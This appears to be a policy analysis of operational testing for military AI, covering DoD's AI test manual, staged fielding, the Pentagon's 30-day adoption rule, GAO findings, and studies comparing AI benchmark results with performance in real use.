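A third choice is to give the aid to 10% of crews while the test is under way. The delay then affects only the other 90%, so its cost falls to 13.5. If the aid has the fault and the army finds it, the early crews have suffered harm of 10. If the army does not find it, every crew eventually gets the faulty aid and the harm is 100. Let s be the share of crews that get the aid early and d the probability that the army finds the fault:

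Expected cost = 2 + 15(1 − s) + 0.3 × [10d + 100(1 − d)]

The 10 in the last term is the early crews' share of the full harm, or 100s. The table compares the choices:

| Choice | Test | Delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field to everyone now | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Test first | 2 | 15 | 9 | 26 |
| Field to 10% during the test, detection stays at 70% | 2 | 13.5 | 11.1 | 26.6 |
| Field to 10% during the test, detection rises to 90% | 2 | 13.5 | 5.7 | 21.2 |

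Releasing the aid to a few crews is slightly worse than testing first if the army learns nothing from them, because they suffer from the fault without helping to find it. If their experience raises the chance of finding the fault to 90%, limited release becomes the best choice by a wide margin. It breaks even with testing first at about 72%, so the crews do not have to reveal much for it to match testing first. But to reach 90%, they have to reveal two thirds of the faults that the test would miss.

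The ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Fielding at once is better than testing first if the loss from delay exceeds 19, which is why the argument for speed is strong in wartime. It is also better if the chance of a serious fault is below about 24%. Quick repairs also favour early fielding. If the developer found and corrected the fault in service after it had done half its harm, the loss would be 15 from fielding at once and 21.5 from testing first.

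A poor test can be worse than none. If the army spends the same time and money on an unrealistic test that finds the fault only 20% of the time, the expected cost is 2 + 15 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 41. If the cuts to DOT&E weakened oversight and lowered the chance of finding the fault from 70% to 50%, the expected cost of testing first would be 32. Officials could then correctly say that the test was no longer worth the wait, but repairing it would be a better remedy than skipping it.

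DOT&E has itself opposed tests that were not worth the delay they would cause. In 2014 it recommended against a planned evaluation of an interim version of the F-35, because the evaluation would only have confirmed known limits and delayed work on the next version. DOT&E reports that the programme's managers agreed.

Starting the test earlier can help more than any choice in the table. If planning and early trials with ordinary crews reduce the loss due to delay from 15 to 5, the loss from testing first is only 16.

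The calculation treats a guaranteed loss of 30 as equal to a 30% chance of losing 100, but an army might reasonably accept a guaranteed loss of more than 30 to avoid the risk of losing 100. Testing before fielding cuts the chance of fielding the fault everywhere from 30% to 9%, and the staged release with 90% detection cuts it to 3%. A programme office that wants to field its system will tend to overestimate the harm from delay and underestimate the chance of a fault. The army should ask people outside the programme for their own estimates before it sees the expected loss from each choice.

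### What staged fielding needs

Staged fielding means releasing a system to a limited group, or for limited uses, and widening the release as evidence from use builds up. Low-rate initial production, by contrast, limits how many copies a service buys but not necessarily how much the first units depend on them. The army needs four things for a staged release to work as it does in the last row of the table.

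Early fielding needs a stated limit of use that matches the evidence. The ten trials took place at a prepared site, so the army might let 20 crews use the aid over open ground in daylight, and require the operator to confirm each mark before reporting it. The crews should know why the limit exists. Otherwise a commander who is short of drones may send theirs over woodland, where the old system failed and the revised one is untested. Because limits tend to slip in this way, the software should also record where and when crews use it.

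Early fielding needs monitoring that can detect faults. Suppose an aid that marks vehicles in flight video stops marking them on one flight in 500. If 20 crews each fly once a day, there is a 43% chance that at least one will encounter the fault within two weeks, and it takes about 75 days to reach a 95% chance. If crews recognise and report only half of these failures, the army needs about 150 days for a 95% chance of receiving a report. Crews can't report missed vehicles that they didn't notice themselves, so analysts should also check the recorded video from a random sample of flights. The early crews should be typical users, because volunteers who like new technology may work around a fault that would stop other crews.

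Congress may require more of this monitoring for AI. The defence policy bill that the House passed in July 2026 would set up a programme to track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The committee's version would also have created a framework for deploying AI models more quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate had not yet debated its own bill when the House voted. The two proposals could work well together, provided incident reports can stop a deployment.

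The army also needs a way to withdraw the aid. For software, this means keeping the old version ready to reinstall and checking that it still works with the control stations. Crews may also need to keep practising searches without the aid. One named person should have the authority to stop the release without the programme manager's consent. If the army has already disposed of the equipment that the new system replaced, withdrawing the system would leave crews with nothing.

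Finally, the army needs rules for widening the release, written before the first crew receives the aid. For example, it might extend the release from 20 crews to 60 after 1,500 flights if analysts find no serious failure, and stop if they find two. Woodland would need its own flights and rule. If half the crews send no data, the army should not widen the release, because those crews may be the ones who switched the aid off. Without such rules, officials can count every month without a reported failure as a success and dismiss any failure as something the next version will fix.

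Some systems do not suit staged fielding. A missile interceptor may not be used until it is needed, so giving it to one unit first would reveal little. A small release also cannot reveal faults that appear only at scale, such as the turbulence behind C-17s flying in formation or a radio network that fails when 200 crews join it. In wartime, every early flight also gives the enemy a chance to study the system before most of the army has it. In such cases, the army must either rely more on realistic tests before fielding or accept that it has had no chance to find the system's most important faults.

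## Operational testing of military AI

The DoD manual DoDM 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, sets out what a realistic test of a system containing AI should include. DoD requires testers to evaluate an AI model both on its own and as part of the complete system, with its operators. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that come with the right answers. The image-recognition aid was trained this way, on pictures in which people had marked the vehicles. Testers can also check its answers against marked pictures, so the result depends heavily on which pictures they choose.

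### Which data the developer may see

The manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check the model's learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the trained model can and cannot do | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judge how the model will perform in operations | No |

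Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and ordinary test data may too. Sharing the test set lets developers and testers measure the model in the same way, but a developer who can see the test set can also fit the model to it, even unintentionally.

Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the aid, each of which is right 85% of the time, and tests them all on the same 200 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, chance will typically move each score about 2.5 points above or below 85%, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 90%. The developer picks that version and reports its score. On pictures not used to choose it, that version will be right about 85% of the time.

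The independent set is meant to prevent this. It may not share any cases with the other three sets, and testers may not show it to the developer. It must represent operations, include some erroneous inputs and contain both new and familiar kinds of examples. The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

Even a secret test set soon loses its independence if testers report a score for every version and the developer keeps whichever does best, because the developer is then also using the hidden pictures to choose a version. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, which helps if testers add new cases faster than the developer can learn from the scores.

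### Knifefish and the familiar seabed

A test can use new recordings and still be too close to the training data. Knifefish is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that the US Navy developed to hunt mines with sonar. After a mission, software helps classify the objects in its recordings. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Criticizes Knifefish Testing Environment As Too Limited* quotes a finding by the test office, DOT&E, that testing took place in "areas and environments similar to those" where developers had trained and tuned the classification algorithm. DOT&E considered the testing adequate for its stated objectives, but could not assess how well Knifefish would perform in new environments.

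The tests provided too little evidence to tell whether Knifefish fails in unfamiliar water, but there are good reasons to expect a lower score there.

A developer might collect sonar recordings in a bay with a flat, sandy bottom where the Navy has laid practice mines. A model trained on these recordings learns to tell the mines from other objects in the bay, such as rocks and fishing gear. It may rely on a cue that works only there, such as the clean sonar shadow a mine casts on smooth sand.

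The developer then sets the confidence level at which the software classifies an object as a mine, choosing one that gives a tolerable number of false alarms in the bay. On a seabed with ten times as many rocks, the same setting would produce about ten times as many false alarms, even if the software was no more likely to misclassify any given rock. The developer also corrects the software's errors, but only those that occurred in the bay, so a fault that appears only in mud or among coral goes uncorrected.

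Finally, the testers take the vehicle to a similar bay. The shadows look right, the confidence level suits the number of rocks, and the developer has already removed the errors that this kind of seabed causes. The score accurately measures how well the developer solved the problem of sandy bays.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software correctly classifies 98% of objects that were in the developer's data, 88% of new objects on the same kind of seabed and 65% of objects on an unfamiliar kind. If half the test objects were in the developer's data and the other half are new objects on the same kind of seabed, the test score is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.88, or 93%. Removing the objects that were in the developer's data lowers the score to 88%, which is closer to the 65% expected on an unfamiliar seabed but still 23 points too high.

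The manual's ban on shared cases would therefore not have been enough for Knifefish, because a new recording of a familiar bay counts as a new case. The manual's requirement for new kinds of examples matters more. Analysts also could not correct the score by reweighting it, because they would have no results from unfamiliar seabeds to weight.

Testers at an independent site would choose a seabed that the developer had never used for training or tuning, and lay their own targets on it. A score close to the earlier one would be evidence that the software had learned to recognise mines in general. From a much lower score, commanders would learn where not to rely on it. The testers would also learn whether detections had fallen or false alarms had risen, two problems that need different repairs.

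One new site is only one example of an unfamiliar seabed. Runs at the same site resemble one another, just as trials by the same operator do, so the earlier formula applies. If the correlation between runs at a site is 0.2, any number of runs there gives at most as much information as 1 / 0.2, or five, independent runs. Five sites could give as much as 25 independent runs. A navy that can afford 50 runs should therefore make ten at each of five sites rather than all 50 at one, if it can also afford to move the equipment.

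Moving the test to a new site may be expensive, because testers can score the software only where they know exactly what is on the seabed, and established ranges have already been surveyed. If the Navy plans to retune the software for each new area in wartime, the test should include retuning, but with only the time and local data a crew would have. Once the developer has used recordings from a site to improve the software, the testers need another site.

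### Measuring the match with real use

Comparing the datasets before the test makes the Knifefish problem easier to see. The manual requires test plans to describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, including where each came from and which operating conditions it covers. It also suggests judging whether a test is adequate with measures of how much the test data differ from the training data and of whether the test data include the combinations of features that occur in operations.

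Test pictures must both differ from the aid's training data and match the planned operation. Pictures of the Arctic would be very different from the training data but useless for an army going to a desert. Pictures from the right desert would match the operation, but if the developer had trained the aid there, they would reveal little about how it performs in unfamiliar conditions.

A dataset can include every condition and still omit difficult combinations of them. Suppose testers classify pictures by terrain (open or woodland), light (day or dusk) and object (tank, truck or tractor). That makes 16 possible pairs of features: four of terrain and light, six of terrain and object, and six of light and object. A set with no pictures of woodland at dusk can still include the other 15 pairs, or 94% of them. But if a unit spends 30% of its flying time over woodland at dusk, the set does not represent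 that 30%. Testers should therefore weight the percentage of pairs covered by the operational profile, but the manual does not specify a formula or a passing score.

Testers need to examine the developer's data to make these comparisons. The manual therefore requires programme managers to secure access to the training data and the models, and requires testers to help write that access into contracts. It allows synthetic data in the independent set, which is useful for rare or dangerous situations. But if testers generate the images with the same simulator that the developer used, they may repeat the Knifefish mistake in simulation.

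The usual accuracy measures can also mislead. The manual specifies recall, the share of real vehicles that the model finds, and precision, the share of its marks that are correct. Precision falls when vehicles are rare, as in the earlier patrol example, so vehicles should be about as rare in the test set as they are in real flights.

### Testing the operator with the model

A good AI aid can still make a crew worse at its job. The aid's own score is the same whether it helps or hurts the crew. Suppose crews find 60% of vehicles under trees without help, and the aid alone finds 50%. If a crew searches as carefully as before and its misses are independent of the aid's, together they will find 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If the crew stops searching and only checks the aid's marks, it will find at most 50%, less than it found without the aid.

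The manual therefore requires testers to examine the person and the machine together. They must measure how often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They must also find out whether users can predict and interpret what it does, including in conditions it cannot handle, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

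Testers should sometimes send crews to places where the aid performs badly, without warning them. A crew that starts searching by eye when the marks become unreliable has passed an important test, even if the software has failed. A questionnaire about trust would be a poor substitute, because a crew may say it trusts the aid and still check every mark, or say it is sceptical and check none.

The complete system also includes the computer that runs the model. Developers often compress a model to fit a small processor, and the manual tells testers to consider how compression or conversion affects it. If testers ran the aid only on a laboratory server but crews receive a compressed copy, the army has fielded an untested version of the model.

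The manual adds attacks on the AI to the survivability tests. Testers must include "evasion", in which an enemy alters an input to fool the model, and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts its training data. An independent test set of ordinary pictures would not reveal whether the model is vulnerable to either attack.

### Updates and drift

An AI system's performance can change in service because developers update the model, or because conditions change while the model stays the same, which is called drift. For example, an aid that learned to recognise vehicles against green leaves might do worse in autumn, or after the enemy buys a new type of truck.

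After an update, testers can run the old and new versions on the independent set and count the negative flips described earlier. Drift is harder to notice because no one has changed anything that would prompt a test. The manual therefore requires a monitoring plan, criteria for further operational testing, and timely detection of changes in the data. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

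An automatic monitor can detect that pictures have become darker or browner, but not whether the aid is missing more vehicles. Checking that requires someone to find the vehicles independently of the aid. If analysts check 100 vehicles a month and the aid normally finds 90, the monthly count will usually vary between about 84 and 96 by chance alone. A fall to 80 would stand out, but a fall to 87 could easily be chance, so small declines take several months to confirm.

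Some models change during the test itself, so test plans must state when and how often developers train the model, including during test events.

### The AI that the manual leaves out

The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. DoD said it would update the manual when test procedures for them matured. As of April 2025, DoD had not marked any changes in the text.

The four datasets do not fit general-purpose models or reinforcement learning well. A request to summarise an intelligence report has many acceptable answers, and two experts may disagree about which is better, whereas a picture either contains a vehicle or does not. Users can also ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything, so testers have no settled operational profile from which to draw the test. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a series of choices towards a goal, such as steering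 a drone through air defences. Testers have no known correct answer to check each choice against, and the damage from an early mistake may appear much later.

Despite the exclusion, the general statute would require a major weapons programme that used generative AI to undergo an operational test before full production. But an office that subscribes to a commercial chatbot is probably not running a major programme, so the statute may not apply either.

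The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a similar gap, since it leaves the testing of generative AI, and a fuller account of reinforcement learning, to later editions. It treats testing older AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software testing. It concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many machine learning components.

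If ten conditions affect the aid and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, and a small change within any one combination may change the aid's answer. According to the guidebook, such features make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests. This is a more basic problem than a shortage of trials, because testers can't assume that the aid will behave similarly in similar conditions, as they often can with a conventional machine at 20°C and 21°C.

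The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, insisting on testable requirements, and having testing inform how units plan to use the system. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For example, an engineer might prove that no small change in brightness can alter the aid's answer for a given picture. But nobody can mathematically define everything that looks like a tractor, so such a proof cannot establish that the aid will recognise a tractor.

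A 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force had considered many of the same problems. It described the service as being in the early stages of adopting modern AI and recommended putting a senior official in charge of championing AI testing. The manual and the guidebook are much more specific about data and procedures, but all three documents were written mainly with machine-learning models for defined tasks in mind. By 2026 the Pentagon was also fielding general-purpose models on a large scale.

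### The 30-day rule

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. It requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, within 30 days of release. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring.

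Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's reasons in a speech that month. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes him as saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained that the department's staffing and committee cycles took months and years.

If a company releases a new model every four months and the Pentagon takes six months to approve each one, troops will never have the latest model. The older model may also be less accurate or easier to attack, so waiting for the test does not protect troops from AI errors. GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the strategy calls for metrics of how new AI affects the mission, which is close to the purpose of an operational test.

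How much testing fits into 30 days depends on what is ready beforehand. If testers already have an independent set of questions with agreed answers, they can run a new model on it within a day and compare it with the old one. They could also have a group of ordinary users on call for a week of realistic tasks. But they could not recruit those users, write the tasks and build the scoring rules in the same month. Nor could they see how people's habits change after three months with the model. The deadline is therefore much easier to defend for a model that helps to draft routine letters than for one that helps to select targets.

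The Pentagon uses general-purpose models for both kinds of work. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department's GenAI.mil platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July. The department has not always moved within a month. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August, after "months of security testing". Such testing is valuable, but even a model that protects information perfectly can give a logistics officer the wrong answer.

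War on the Rocks reports that in Operation Epic Fury, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had shared the checking around the clock, each would have had just under half an hour per target, and less if they had other duties. The system was fast, but to judge its effectiveness, testers would also need to know how many targets were correct, how many errors people caught and what the same staff would have achieved without the model.

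The article supports removing unnecessary barriers but argues that a 30-day deadline can defeat its own purpose. If nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators will learn not to trust it and will work around it. The article also warns that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will persuade operators to defer too much. Both could happen in the same force, since one unit may have seen the model fail and another may not.

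Under its strategy, the department set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed the deadline and gave no account of the projects' status. The department has asked others to accept more risk in return for speed, but it has not yet published results showing what that speed achieved. The delay is not evidence that the technology failed.

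The waiver board poses a more lasting problem for testing. DoDM 5000.101 is department policy, so in principle the board could waive any of its requirements that go beyond the law. Until now, DOT&E's director has approved exceptions for programmes on the office's oversight list. It is unclear whether the board has waived any of the manual's requirements. ZDNet Korea's *"완벽보다 속도"... 美 전쟁부, 30일 내 AI 배포 '속도전' 선언* reports that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering leads the board. That official also oversees developmental testing and, since August 2025, the Pentagon's chief AI office. This may help settle disputes quickly, but it makes one official responsible for both the pace of adoption and much of the testing that could slow it.

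*What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that told national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster but also emphasised reliability and human oversight. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that agencies seemed to have put acceleration and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

### What GAO found in ten projects

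The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. For its October review, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most had taken at least initial steps to apply the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

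The answers about use in the field were less reassuring. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This could be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks is more likely to find some. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. That is harder to excuse, because without monitoring, drift can go unnoticed until it causes a visible failure.

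According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four officials also said that no requirement for their project matched the tenets. Testers usually build their plans around requirements, so they may not test a quality that nobody has required. However, the tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

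Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey also recorded what officials said about their procedures and did not measure whether the AI worked, so a project with excellent paperwork could still have the Knifefish problem.

The review's findings about staff do not depend on the survey, and they show shortages in addition to the cuts to DOT&E. The Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust in AI through rigorous testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts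 of the department solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those parts told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the chief AI office was being reorganised. GAO replied that having the right staff would help the department adopt AI faster, and recommended that it address the shortage and give the council a formal charter. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but KJZZ reports that it had carried out neither by 22 October.

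## AI test results compared with performance in use

GAO's survey of ten Pentagon projects recorded how officials managed their AI, but not whether the AI helped anyone. Civilian researchers have studied more directly whether AI helps people. Most of their work concerns large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually report these models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

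A model with a high benchmark score can still perform poorly in use. Its users may not know how to get good answers from it, or their work may differ from the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark may measure something other than what users want, and the model, the users or the work may have changed since the test. These causes need different remedies. For example, testing a model on a harder medical exam would not help patients who leave out their most important symptom when they consult it.

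### The user

In 2024, University of Oxford researchers led by Andrew Bean ran a trial that isolated the effect of the user unusually well. They gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. Participants had to suggest what the condition was and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any source they liked.

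Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without the models chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition more often, in 47% of cases.

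The transcripts help explain the gap. Many users left out details that the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and users did not reliably pick the right one. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have badly overestimated how well real people would do.

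The participants were reading about an imaginary illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them better. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score would not show this, because exam questions already contain the details.

GPT-4o helped clinicians in a deployment in Kenya. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built the model into its electronic records as a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

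AI Consult read the clinician's notes during the visit, so it did not depend on the user to ask a good question. It interrupted only when it found a potentially serious problem. Its users were also trained to judge its advice. Even so, they left many serious warnings unresolved at first, and did better after Penda coached them and tracked their responses. The two studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but GPT-4o's medical knowledge was evidently good enough to be useful when the model received the right information.

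Users also seem to have limited what models could do in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners learn laboratory skills that could be misused to make a virus. Governments and AI companies worry about this partly because leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

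Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from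 mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Four in ten people given access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The models' output was also part of the problem, because it often included incorrect DNA sequences. The written tests had also never required anyone to keep cells alive. The Oxford trial is clearer evidence about users because it tested the models and the people on the same problems.

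Studies disagree about which programmers gain most from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers with data to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Several earlier studies found that beginners gain more.

### The mix of tasks

AI can also add little when its users are already experienced. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The study covered 16 programmers working on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed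 on each one, so the same people worked both with and without AI.

The programmers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

In an earlier controlled trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. According to Becker and colleagues, those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, were 56% faster. The 2025 tools were much better than that version of Copilot, so weaker AI cannot explain the later slowdown.

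The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most programming work and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. The real projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, some unwritten. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best.

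Two programmers could disagree about whether AI helps them and both be right, because their operational profiles, or mixes of tasks, differ. Suppose AI cuts the time for small new programs by 56% and adds 19% to the time for work on large, familiar ones. Someone who normally spends 20% of the week on new programs and the rest on familiar ones would need 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 1.19, or 1.04 times as long to do the same work with AI. For someone who spends 70% of the week on new programs, the figure is 0.67. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different people and tools.

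Becker and colleagues also found signs that programmers relied on AI when it was not worth using, so the task mix is only part of the explanation. Their sample was small, and they warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some systems in other fields also do worse in use than in the laboratory because their test scenarios were unrealistic. Developers often can't get enough sensitive real data, such as bank records, so they train and test on simplified versions. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much of the gap it accounts for.

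### The outcome measured

The programmers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%, although it had made them slower. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. METR (2025) considered the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the slowdown itself.

This casts doubt on judging AI by asking users how much time it saves them. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, note that estimates of the return on AI currently rely on surveys of executives, who are further from the work than the people who use AI.

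Counting output avoids this problem, but the result depends on which output is counted. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives average output after programmers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

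| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that programmers package for others to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for this work, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. If code and human work have equal weight at one stage of production, that value gives:

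Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both set to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, and the equal weights are a simplifying assumption. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people could not review it any faster.

The study did not assign tools at random, so programmers may have adopted them just as they began a busy project. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching programmers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and repeating the analysis for coding tools without AI. The count of releases could understate the benefit if programmers now put more into each release.

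Data from four app marketplaces make a large hidden benefit in new software less likely. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. But users may need time to find good new apps, and the data omit software that companies write for themselves.

In the Kenyan study, the researchers also had to decide what to count. They found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling no better, although fewer errors in the records should lead to healthier patients. Many patients recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does, so detecting an effect on health could take a much larger study.

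### Miles driven and reported crashes

Companies that operate driverless cars have years of data from public roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the figures that regulators collect do not settle whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and each time the automated system stopped driving and a person took over, called a "disengagement". A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its safety drivers to step in early, can report more disengagements than one that does neither, even if its system is better. The reports left out testing on private roads and in other states, and the state's motor vehicle department does not present them as comparisons between companies.

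The federal regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports. Some are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. The reports also don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has twice as many crashes as one with 10 in 2 million miles, but a lower crash rate.

Mileage alone is even less informative. A million uneventful miles on empty desert roads are weak evidence of how a car will perform in rush-hour city traffic.

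A valid comparison between driverless cars and human drivers has to match the driving conditions. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on motorways, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 1.25. A driverless fleet that drives only on city streets and has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles has 25% fewer per mile than people on the same streets, but 20% more than the overall human average. Differences in location, weather and time of day can distort the comparison in the same way.

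Crash counts for the company's cars and for human drivers also have to include the same kinds of crashes. If the company reports every scrape and human drivers report only half of theirs, the company's cars will appear to crash twice as often when the true rates are equal. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only serious crashes, which people almost always report, but that comparison takes far more miles. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule for failure-free tests given earlier, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the national one.

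Lin and colleagues point to a study by Kusano and others at Waymo, a robotaxi company, as stronger evidence than the regulators' counts. The study covered 7.14 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about three crashes instead of twenty, a difference too large to be due to chance. But human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than 0.1 deaths over that distance, so the study could not show whether Waymo's cars were less likely to kill someone. Waymo has since published comparisons over much greater distances.

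Waymo's own staff did the analysis, partly because the company has the detailed mileage records. Outsiders can't fully check such a study without those records, so Lin and colleagues call for transparent methods and, where possible, independent replication. Updates also change the software, so a long record may consist mainly of miles driven by older versions.

### Change over time

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to keep up with better tools. According to METR (2026), 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks. For the returning programmers, AI now appeared to reduce the time tasks took by 18% (confidence interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase). For the new programmers, the apparent reduction was 4% (confidence interval: 15% reduction to 9% increase).

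METR considers the new data unreliable, although they appear to reverse the first result. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

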